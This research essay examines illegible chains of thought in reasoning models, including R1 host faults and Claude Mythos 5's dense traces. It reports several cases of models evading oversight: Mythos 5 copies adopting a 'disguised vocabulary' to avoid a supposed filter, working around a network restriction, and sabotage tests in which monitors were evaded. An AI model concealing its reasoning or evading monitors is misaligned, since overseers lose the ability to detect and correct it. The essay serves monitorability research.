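V3.2's clipped lines are odd but readable. The traces from DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, seemed much less so. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Arun Jose, 2025) describes traces that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before a perfectly coherent final answer. One trace contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

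*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, April 2026) repeated the R1 experiment on a copy of the model hosted by a different company, and the gibberish disappeared. R1 is therefore the clearest case for explaining strange text as sampling and serving noise.

### How an undamaged model can produce stray words

Temperature is the simplest cause. If p is the probability the model gives a token, a temperature of T changes it to:

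new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1, the software picks a senseless token once in 100 steps on average. At 0.7 the chance falls to about 0.003%, and at 1.3 it rises to about 20%. Real probabilities don't follow such a simple pattern, but a modest change in temperature can still turn prose into nonsense.

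La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured the effect of sampling temperature on 13 fairly small open-weight models. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six scored lower because many more of their outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1 share the same pretrained base but lost 19 and 38 points, so later training affects how much accuracy a model loses.

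Software can also discard the least likely tokens before each draw. In the fragile models, the best of these filters brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7. A host that ignores a customer's temperature or filter settings can therefore return garbled text even when nothing is wrong with the model.

Reduced numerical precision is another possible cause. Hosts often save memory and money by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The rounding slightly changes every probability, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another put them at 46.64% and 46.65%. Software that always picks the most likely token would write "know" in the first run and "have" in the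 second, and everything after that word could differ too.

Yuan and colleagues ran a small model distilled from R1 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, its accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its outputs varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that changing the precision altered the outputs of reasoning models more often than those of ordinary models of the same size.

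However, "know" and "have" are both sensible words. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that quantization mostly disturbs the choice of token where the model was already unsure, which leads to more hesitation. On 500 maths problems, a small model found the right answer but failed to commit to it 19 times before quantization and 64 times after one aggressive method.

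Rounding part of a model's internal state can also produce traces that never end. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) describes this in Qwen3.5-9B, whose design differs from R1's.

DeepSeek's large models seem to lose little accuracy when quantized to 3 or 4 bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) tested an update of V3, the model R1 was built on. Average accuracy fell by 1.35% with a standard 4-bit version, 1.85% with a 3-bit one and 14.66% with a 2-bit one. Ordinary quantization is therefore a weak explanation for gibberish from R1, though extreme quantization might cause it.

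A faulty deployment can make a senseless token likely, which rounding rarely does. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English prompt. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week. Anyone who collected Claude's output during that time could have mistaken the foreign characters for a habit the model had learned.

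### Why one bad token can lead to more

A stray word stays in the text the model uses to predict every later token. Fluent English is most likely to be followed by more fluent English, but fragments in the last few lines make further fragments more likely, because broken passages in the model's training text tend to be followed by more broken text.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows a similar effect with ordinary mistakes. The researchers inserted errors into a model's record of its earlier turns in a long task. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. The experiment measured wrong answers, not strange words, so it supports this account of gibberish only by analogy.

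Longer texts are also more likely to contain errors. If a fault inserted a stray token once in every 5,000 on average, a 10,000-token trace would have an 86% chance of containing at least one, compared with 6% for a 300-token answer. This could help explain why Jose saw garbled traces followed by clean answers, and why the traces were worse on harder questions, which usually take longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the model also had to recover after pages of nonsense. In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured copies of R1 sometimes garble their answers too.

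### Jose's study and the rerun

Jose evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often wrote illegible traces. Claude models wrote more legible ones, and larger models' traces tended to be less legible than those of smaller models trained in the same way. In the R1 experiment, the model answered each of the first 100 questions in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, three times. Jose removed the answer choices to make the questions harder, and GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility.

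Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to competing hosts. The settings allowed two hosts, but every request went to Targon.

The published examples surprised nostalgebraist, who had read many R1 traces and found even the long ones fluent. The examples looked like tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, quite unlike o3's recurring words. Jose replied that the hosts with clean traces were the ones marked as running a quantized R1, which made the copies that produced garbled traces look more authentic.

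For the rerun, nostalgebraist used Jose's code and changed only the host. By then OpenRouter offered R1 from just two companies, Azure and Novita. Azure's copy often returned no final answer, apparently because it reached its output limit while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist used Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
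| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon percentages are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's published data. They differ slightly from the paper's figure of 29.4% of traces in the worst group, but the contrast with Novita is large with either figure. The problems GPT-4o identified in the worst Novita traces were repetitive explanations and confusing chemical notation, faults also found in ordinary technical prose.

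The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. A host can easily damage a model by accident but is unlikely to improve it, so Novita's copy is probably closer to the one DeepSeek released.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it uses the questions on which Targon's copy wrote its worst traces and counts the errors from those same runs. New runs on Targon might have done somewhat better on those questions. The difference over all the questions, 40.3% against 28.8%, doesn't have this problem and is in the same direction.

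Nobody has established what was wrong with Targon's copy. Quantization doesn't explain the difference, because both hosts appear to have used the same 8-bit format. Jose had noticed that a low temperature reduced the gibberish. That would fit a sampling fault, but a lower temperature would also hide many other faults. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist could not compare either host with an official copy.

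Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that the grader had given inflated scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow, though this seemed a smaller problem than the host. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and detecting it with a language model. Its author found that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and suspected that the graders were penalising Chinese words that made sense in context.

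After the rerun, R1 is no longer an example of a model whose training left its traces full of gibberish. The result doesn't apply to o3's recurring words, since o3 was served by its own developer, or to R1-Zero, whose poor readability DeepSeek itself reported. It also covers only noise added when someone runs a finished model. Accidental wording that training has reinforced would appear on every host.

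### Whether the illegible text helped the model

Jose also argued that models use their illegible reasoning, citing a prefill test, in which a researcher supplies the beginning of a trace and the model has to work from it. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%.

Cutting off a trace in this way also shortens it, and removing the second half of a clear trace would probably lower accuracy too. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the trace lost gibberish, lost the ordinary reasoning that came after it, or simply became shorter. Cutting the same amount from legible traces would separate these possibilities. If any of the traces came from a faulty copy of R1, they would also be weak evidence of how the model normally reasons.

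In a comment on Jose's work, the researcher who had questioned the graders described a follow-up on QwQ. The researcher gave QwQ a complete trace, collected several answers and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on the same question. Traces that GPT-4o had scored as more illegible seemed to help more, but this effect disappeared once the researcher controlled for length. Longer traces contain more working and more opportunities for odd text, so illegible traces can look helpful even if the odd text contributes nothing. The researcher did not write the result up in full because the legibility scores seemed unreliable.

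Jose thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host than R1's did, but is not confident. In another test, Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy. More legible traces tended to have more accurate answers on some questions and less accurate answers on others.

Jose argued that R1's higher accuracy on Novita did not prove the gibberish useless. Illegible reasoning could help a model reach an answer even if clear reasoning would have helped more, and Jose would find it concerning if a model could use text that people can't monitor. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed and said the post had meant only that the gibberish was worse than legible reasoning. However, nostalgebraist had not tested whether it was better than nothing, which would mean stopping R1 when the nonsense begins and asking for an answer.

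### Checking a host before interpreting its traces

Jose later wrote that testing the model's abilities on several hosts would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels. Anyone who finds strange traces can begin the same way, by running a benchmark on which the official model has a published score. The questions and settings must match those used for that score. The rerun's figures can't be used for this check because it removed the answer choices, which makes GPQA harder than the standard version.

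Researchers can judge a host better by comparing it with a copy of the official parameters run on their own hardware than with a published score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, began comparing hosts with such copies in August 2026. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the hosts with the tightest output limits got no more than half the reference score on a hard science test, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

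Such limits can also mislead people studying terse wording. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring hosts produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. A reader who saw only those shorter outputs might attribute their brevity to the model's training when the host had imposed it.

Researchers also need to choose one host and record it. OpenRouter chooses the host by default, and its choice can change between runs. Logs from the QwQ experiments show that one configuration sent 90% of its requests to a host called Nebius in one run and 15% in another. If the baseline and the main experiment use different mixtures of hosts, a difference between hosts can be mistaken for an experimental effect, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

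A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee clean text, though. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported in August 2025, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's account in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. A model might likewise write a few senseless words in its reasoning trace and still get the answer right. Running the same prompts on a second host that also passes the accuracy check would help catch such faults.

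## Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5: dense reasoning from a developer known for readable traces

Until mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models were the usual example of reasoning traces in plain English. Jose had found their traces more legible than R1's, and a commenter familiar with OpenAI's raw traces noted that Claude's lacked even mild compression, such as "linter complaining" for "The linter is complaining". In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied them, describes their reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models.

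Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical parameters, so findings about the reasoning of one should apply to the other. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra filters on subjects such as hacking and biology. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.

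According to Anthropic, most of the dense text is telegraphic or full of jargon, much like OpenAI's clipped style, and in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible. Anthropic has access to every trace its models write, so its description doesn't depend on leaks or a few excerpts chosen by outsiders.

### Comparing legibility between Claude models

Anthropic measured legibility as part of an automated audit. Investigator models ran about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios, which ranged from routine use to opportunities for misconduct. A judge model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures, including "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defined as un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow.

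Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible thinking than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the scenarios varied widely, the result suggests the density isn't limited to one kind of task. Anthropic cautions that absolute scores depend on the scenarios chosen, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single score. The judge could also have favoured a familiar style, since Mythos Preview was one of the models compared.

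The audit separately measured "unfaithful thinking", meaning reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output. On this measure, Mythos 5 was similar to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and much better than Sonnet 4.6, even though Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was clearer.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 was investigating apparent tampering with its experiment files when it wrote "the .bak证明 original dead=7" in the middle of an English sentence. A .bak file is a backup and 证明 means "prove", so the phrase seems to mean that the backup proves the original count of dead features was seven. The Chinese word has the right meaning and is in the right place, like many of GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words, though Anthropic describes the text as strange and seemingly corrupted. Anthropic had also seen unexpected language switching in the training of earlier Claude models.

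### The card puzzle

The most extreme example comes from Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, used two older Claude models to summarise them, and had researchers review the results. The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible in a few training tasks when it worked for a long time. It began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, then typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

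Anthropic found the highest rate of illegible reasoning in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of the puzzle's long traces started out readable and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published part of one and labelled it an extreme example. The excerpt has hyphens between nearly all its words, is full of arrows, ticks, crosses, capital letters and rows of skull emojis, and ends with "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

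Parts of the excerpt are easier to understand than they look. The notation fits a solitaire game similar to FreeCell, in which the player moves cards between columns and can park single cards in a few spare cells. "t1" seems to mean the first column, and "dig" seems to mean removing cards to reach the ones underneath. Curly brackets appear to list the parked cards, followed by the number of free cells. On that reading, one stretch of the trace goes like this:

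| As written | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| "{6♠}+2" | The 6 of spades is in a cell, and two cells are free |
| "+9♥-(t1-dig):-{6♠ 9♥}+1" | Digging in column 1 puts the 9 of hearts in a cell, and one is free |
| "+4♣-(t2-dig):-{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" | Digging in column 2 adds the 4 of clubs, and all the cells are full |
| "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" | The 8 of hearts now needs a cell, but none is free |

The model then considers digging in column 6 before column 2, runs out of cells again and writes the scream. The plan is coherent and includes a running count of available cells, and someone who knew the game could check it with some effort. Other phrases, such as "THE-TRIANGLE" and "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER", look like private names for obstacles. A reader would probably need the earlier part of the trace to understand them.

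The passage is therefore quite different from the "token soup" that a faulty host produced from R1. A software fault would be unlikely to keep the card counts consistent, or to stop just before the model used a tool. The passage also differs from o3's strings of "illusions" and "overshadow", because most of its symbols have a recognisable function.

Some of the notation is probably a form of compression. "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" replaces a whole sentence, and the model can reuse the pattern at every step. But the passage also wastes tokens. A skull seems to mark a dead end, and the model writes two, three or four where one would do, which saving tokens can't explain. The scream and the German swear word "verdammt" add nothing to the plan. The hyphens may be wasteful too, because a hyphen, unlike a space, often needs its own token in OpenAI's published tokenizers, though Claude's tokenizer may work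 differently.

1a3orn's account of spandrels would predict a mixture of useful and useless habits. Such habits could easily build up in the card puzzle because it is a narrow task where the same few objects come up constantly. DeepSeek V3.2's ordering puzzles are similarly narrow and repetitive, and its traces also became more clipped as they went on.

Frustration doesn't explain why the finished Mythos 5 had less legible reasoning than Mythos Preview. Overall signs of frustration and anxiety fell during Mythos 5's training and ended at about the same level as Mythos Preview's. In a separate review of training transcripts, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was much more prone than Opus 4.8 to sudden outbursts, often with swearing, which might suggest that the model writes illegibly when it is, in some functional sense, frustrated.

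A mistaken belief that tokens are running out may also make the wording denser. In one test, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after a single tool call. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns such activity into a written description. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. The link to dense wording is speculation, as Anthropic did not connect the two and warns that the tool can invent details.

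Pilot users inside and outside Anthropic said the text the model wrote for them was also dense and hard to follow in places, and that the model volunteered fewer explanations of its work. Anthropic says none of the pilot feedback was entirely new for its models. Still, habits from the trace could have spread to the answers, since the same parameters produce both.

### Deliberate changes to the wording

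The model had no obvious reason to hide its plans for a card game, so the puzzle is weak evidence that Mythos 5 makes its reasoning obscure on purpose. However, Anthropic found one episode in which the model chose to disguise its words. Several copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems had accidentally been given the same directory and files, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and killing the processes, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

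In this episode, unlike the others in this history, the model gave a reason for changing its wording, which was to avoid a reader. The model explained the plan first, so the change was easy to understand. A model that switched to a disguised vocabulary without announcing it would be much harder to catch. Anthropic found only one such dispute between agents in the internal traffic it monitored.

Mythos 5 is fairly good at controlling its wording when told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, repeated OpenAI's test of whether models can follow instructions about their traces. In results shared with Anthropic, Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. All three rates exceed OpenAI's highest figure, 15.4%.

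Much of the gap may come from the prompt. AISI searched for the prompt that would get the best results, which helped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 a great deal but not Mythos Preview. When Anthropic compared AISI's prompt with OpenAI's original, Mythos 5 improved more than any other model tested. OpenAI's low figures therefore measure how often models follow such instructions under one prompt, and the models may be able to follow them much more often. The right prompt might even get Mythos 5 to reason in full sentences, although neither AISI nor Anthropic reports trying that instruction.

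Mythos 5's control over its reasoning trace doesn't explain why its reasoning is dense. Mythos Preview had more control over its trace in AISI's test, but wrote more legible reasoning in Anthropic's audit.

### The trace exposed by Fable 5

In July 2026 a user of Claude's web interface posted what appeared to be raw reasoning from Fable 5 as it worked on a programming problem. The text included the line "DATA DATA DATA. GO." and enough mathematical notation that one reader asked whether symbols such as ∃ ("there exists") were common in reasoning traces. Because the text came from a user rather than Anthropic, it is weaker evidence than the card-puzzle excerpt. The repeated "DATA", like the repeated skulls in that excerpt, uses extra tokens without adding information.

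One commenter wondered whether the exposed text was a random breakdown or Fable 5's normal way of reasoning. The commenter had seen open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi break down in their traces, but had never seen them make progress on a problem in such strange language. If the text was typical of Fable 5, the commenter argued, reinforcement learning could change a model more than people had assumed, and powerful AI might arrive sooner.

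Others were less surprised. One said the trace fitted the trend in leaked reasoning from frontier models, mostly OpenAI's, over the previous year and a half. Another pointed out that Anthropic had already published the card-puzzle example. They thought the leak added little, because people already knew this kind of training could make reasoning hard to parse.

The commenters then discussed how far the wording might drift from ordinary English. The first commenter expected that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning would lead a model to invent an alien language, since nothing rewards it for using English. A sceptic replied that people don't seem to reason better in invented languages such as Esperanto, and that if a much better language for thinking were possible, someone would probably have created it. A more moderate suggestion was that models would keep English and add words for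 new concepts. As an analogy, one participant imagined a society that spent 10,000 years on an island devoted to chess, and guessed that its language would change a lot.

The card-puzzle excerpt supports the moderate suggestion. The model still writes mostly in English but has added a specialised notation for one game. The excerpt is much weaker evidence for a general new language, because Anthropic found illegible reasoning in only a few training tasks. The leaked programming trace would strengthen the case if it is genuine and typical, but a single post can't establish that it is either.

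### Can monitors still follow the reasoning?

Anthropic tested this directly with mathematics and physics problems from OpenAI's monitorability suite. Each problem has only a few known routes to the answer. If a model answers correctly but mentions none of them in its trace, it has probably skipped steps or written them illegibly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned a known route about as often as recent Claude models did, so its density was not enough to hide the main line of argument on these problems. However, the problems may not have produced the very long traces in which the card-puzzle reasoning broke down.

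A second test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitoring model looks for signs of sabotage. Mythos 5 almost never completed the harmful task undetected when the monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 14.4% of the time when the monitor could see only its visible output. An older model could therefore still get a lot of useful information from the trace.

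Anthropic then searched for instructions that would help Mythos 5 avoid detection. The most effective instructions raised its success rate to 9.2% by making it follow a rigid template that left no room to discuss the harmful task. The monitor missed the sabotage mostly because the trace no longer mentioned it, not because of shorthand. Rewriting the trace in clear English would not have restored the missing information.

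AISI was more pessimistic. In its sabotage tests, Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 at completing harmful side tasks undetected. It could often do the main task and the harmful one without writing any reasoning, although its attacks then tended to be less subtle. Against a weak monitor that saw only the model's actions, more than 60% of the attacks succeeded. The monitor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run, was below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some attacks.

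AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it would be harder to monitor than the recent Opus models, but considered it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in the tasks and monitors. Both sets of results suggest that unwritten reasoning is a bigger problem for monitors than densely written reasoning.

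The model's reasoning about misconduct was often quite plain. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. Before trying to fix prices with competitors, the model described doing so as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". During coding work inside Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote that it was working around a network restriction and that this could count as evading security controls. These examples may make the model's reasoning seem more readable than it is. A monitor or a person is more likely to notice misconduct in plain English than in invented shorthand, so the examples that developers find and publish will tend to be readable.

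### Somewhat clearer reasoning in Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one set of parameters. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored lower for illegible thinking than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.

The September audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions and used Mythos 5 instead of Mythos Preview as the judge, so its scores can't be compared directly with June's. Its ranking is still informative. Mythos 5 rated its own reasoning as less legible than Mythos 5.1's, even though it might have been expected to find its own style easy to follow.

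Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model at the time, so reasoning does not have to become less legible as a model becomes more capable. The score of the less capable Sonnet 5 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic doesn't explain why Mythos 5.1 improved. The cause could be different training tasks, different example texts or more pressure on the traces.

Clearer text did not make Mythos 5.1 easier to monitor in every way. The model controlled its reasoning text more reliably than earlier models, except Mythos Preview, which it surpassed only sometimes. In LinuxArena, another sabotage test, Anthropic tuned the prompts to help the model, which then evaded the monitor 22% of the time with written reasoning turned off and 13.9% of the time with it on. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

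### Training pressure on Claude's traces

Claude's traces may never have been a good example of what a model writes when nobody trains its reasoning. In the June card, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had led to "accidental chain-of-thought supervision" during Mythos 5's training, meaning that training acted on the text of the trace as well as the result. Anthropic says the errors affected a small fraction of episodes and had also occurred with some earlier models.

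A small fraction can still matter, because even a weak preference about wording could have a visible effect if it always pushed in the same direction, as the length penalty did in Clark and colleagues' experiment. But that penalty applied throughout training, while Anthropic's errors affected only some episodes. The effect would also depend on what the graders rewarded. The style of a trace might not affect the score at all if the grader checked for a correct answer, but a grader that assessed helpfulness or tone might favour polite, complete sentences.

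Accidental supervision seems unlikely to have made Mythos 5's reasoning denser, because a grader that judges writing quality probably wouldn't reward invented jargon and skulls. If the errors affected the style at all, they probably made the traces more readable, and the reasoning became harder to read for some other reason.

Anthropic could also have shaped the traces without grading them. Mythos 5's training data includes synthetic text from other models. If some of that text was reasoning by older Claude models, Mythos 5 could have learned their plain style by imitation, just as GPT-5 may have picked up "marinade" from o3. Training on answers could have had a similar effect, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the reasoning. The commenter who noted the lack of compression in Claude's traces thought Anthropic had obviously put some pressure on them, intentionally or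 as a side effect, because they read so much like the friendly English of Claude's answers.

The change in Mythos 5 therefore has two plausible explanations. The first is that training kept earlier Claude models' traces readable, and Mythos 5 drifted because that influence had weakened or because reinforcement learning had become strong enough to overcome it. In that case, a developer would have to maintain readable English. The second is that the plain style was mostly a habit from pretraining that earlier Claude models had little reason to lose, and Mythos 5 developed its own notation after spending long enough on tasks like the card puzzle. Readable English would then be a reasonable default for a model with less of this training.

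The June card hints that Anthropic may have knowingly accepted denser reasoning as a trade-off. Anthropic had Mythos Preview read a near-final draft of the card's safety findings, along with internal discussions, and comment on whether the draft was fair. Mythos Preview's review listed reasoning legibility among the regressions from earlier models. It also said Anthropic had anticipated some regressions as likely consequences of decisions "made to improve other aspects of the model", but didn't name the decisions or the regressions. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. If legibility was one of the anticipated regressions, Anthropic may have accepted it in return for a benefit such as better performance or less pressure on the traces.

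Publishing each Claude model's share of affected episodes alongside its legibility score would help test the first account. If models with more accidental supervision consistently wrote clearer traces, the training errors would plausibly be part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic changes many other things between models. Training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the errors and one without, would isolate the effect of the errors.

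## Comparisons across developers and the dispute over whether drift is the default

The uncertainty about Claude's traces is part of a wider disagreement. Schoen thinks that a model trained on outcomes drifts from ordinary language unless its developer prevents it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that most reasoning models' traces stay readable and that OpenAI's are the exception. They argued about this online until the spring of 2026 without reaching agreement.

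### Six possible causes

In October 2025 1a3orn listed six possible causes of strange wording, with a rough way to test for each. Several can operate at once.

| Cause | What the odd text would be | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | Words that let the model reason more efficiently | Deleting them lowers accuracy a lot |
| Spandrels | Accidents that training never removed | Deleting them changes little or nothing |
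| Context refresh | Filler that helps the model abandon a failing approach | It comes in long blocks, and deleting it lowers accuracy somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | A disguise for the model's plans | It increases when someone is likely to check the trace |
| Natural drift | New usages that are no better than the old ones | Forcing the model back to ordinary language costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned routines interfering with each other | It appears mostly on unusual questions and doesn't grow much over training |

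The results from o3 fit poorly with deliberate obfuscation. By 1a3orn's figures, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does when answering science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests. A model hiding its plans should use the word more in the alignment tests. 1a3orn also sees no easy way for training to teach such a disguise unless the developer trains on the trace's contents.

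Conflicting shards, meaning competing tendencies within a model that interfere with each other, might explain an occasional muddle in its wording. But o3's odd words became far more common during capabilities training, and 1a3orn doesn't expect conflicting shards alone to cause a large increase.

One possible explanation for repetitive loops is context refresh, in which the model takes a break from a problem, much as a person might go for a walk when stuck. In one o3 trace, the model keeps repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the question. If such breaks led to more correct answers, training would reinforce them. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because o3's long loops appeared mainly after safety training, not while it was learning to solve problems.

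In human languages, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (r + b)^a, where a and b are constants. 1a3orn expects any language a model really thinks in, including a new one, to follow this pattern, known as the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. Random typing produces a similar curve, however, so a match would prove little, and a clear mismatch would be more informative.

1a3orn's firmest conclusion was that people are too quick to explain the odd wording as a more efficient language. The causes can also follow one another. A word might start as an accident, persist because it breaks up repetitive reasoning, and only later acquire a meaning.

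### How useless wording survives training

1a3orn compares a spandrel to an athlete's lucky socks. The athlete wins a few big games in red socks and keeps wearing them because it is hard to know what caused the wins. Reinforcement learning is even less able to isolate the cause of a success, since it gives every token in a successful trace the same credit.

For example, suppose a model writes 16 traces for one problem and 12 of them succeed. In two of the 16, the model needlessly repeats a word, which doesn't affect the answer. GRPO gives each correct trace an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

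| Outcome of the two traces with the repetition | Chance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | +1.15 |
| One right, one wrong | 40% | −1.15 |
| Both wrong | 5% | −3.46 |

Training updates reinforce the repetition more often than they discourage it, but the discouraging updates are larger on average, so the net effect is exactly zero. This holds even though the repetition tends to follow good reasoning, because the model also succeeds after the same reasoning when it doesn't repeat the word.

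The argument therefore explains why useless wording can survive, but it is less able to explain why a particular word becomes common. That explanation also requires chance. A real run has a limited number of samples, so a habit can become more common at random, and nothing reverses the increase. Grammar drifted in this way in Clark and colleagues' sentence-writing runs without penalties.

On this account, spandrels and drift arise in much the same way, but deleting words from the trace should distinguish them. Deleting a spandrel should do no harm because it means nothing, whereas deleting a drifted word such as "watchers" could hurt the reasoning because it still has a meaning. Replacing "watchers" with "graders" should do no harm, since that keeps the meaning.

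In a comment on 1a3orn's list, Jose suggested a middle position, that the odd tokens give the model extra steps of computation for reasoning but carry no reasoning themselves. Removing them would then hurt performance a little. Schoen agreed. Another commenter described silently chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics, and suggested that models might learn to use certain words the same way.

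### Schoen's case for drift as the default

Schoen claims that training on outcomes alone significantly changes what words mean in reasoning traces, which makes it harder for people to spot misbehaviour. The claim doesn't require an alien language or endless loops of "disclaim", and Schoen thinks developers could probably prevent the problem without much effort if they were disciplined about it. Length penalties add compression, but Schoen regards changed meanings as the bigger threat to legibility.

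People keep their language stable partly because others have to understand them, but a reasoning trace only has to be useful to the model that wrote it.

The o3 checkpoints are Schoen's best evidence because they show word usage changing during training. R1-Zero and Meta's coding model CWM are evidence from other developers that training on outcomes can produce hard-to-read text. Schoen also cites OpenAI's earlier work on prover-verifier games, in which a weaker model checks a stronger one's solutions, as a sign that making reasoning legible can reduce a model's performance.

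Schoen therefore treats very readable traces as a reason to ask what the developer did to produce them. Schoen had argued for some time that training pressure had reached Claude's traces, and the argument looked stronger after Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally supervised them. Schoen also suspects that training pressure made the traces of OpenAI's later GPT-5 models friendlier.

Schoen warned that if readers accept the alternative explanation, that a developer with readable traces has simply become better at training, they won't ask whether it trained the traces to look good. 1a3orn objected that a belief's effect on developers has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

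### The case that OpenAI's models are the exception

According to nostalgebraist, who disputes that drift is the default, no other developer's models write reasoning traces nearly as idiosyncratic as those of o3 or its checkpoints from before safety training. The models with readable traces include Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and LongCat. Some of them are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning normally produced o3's style, another developer should have arrived at it by following a simple recipe and not worrying about legibility.

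nostalgebraist illustrated the difference with excerpts from R1 and o3 on the same chemistry question. R1 reasons in full sentences about whether it has misread the name of a compound. o3 begins with recognisable chemistry, then writes "Simpler: Use bridging illusions" and later "Let's marinade."

nostalgebraist doesn't claim that friendly English is the natural result of training. The view is that there is little evidence about what makes traces legible, that current models can do well with or without readable traces, and that the outcome depends on messy details such as the text a model learned from before reinforcement learning began. A model that starts with clear reasoning may keep it because nothing pushes it elsewhere.

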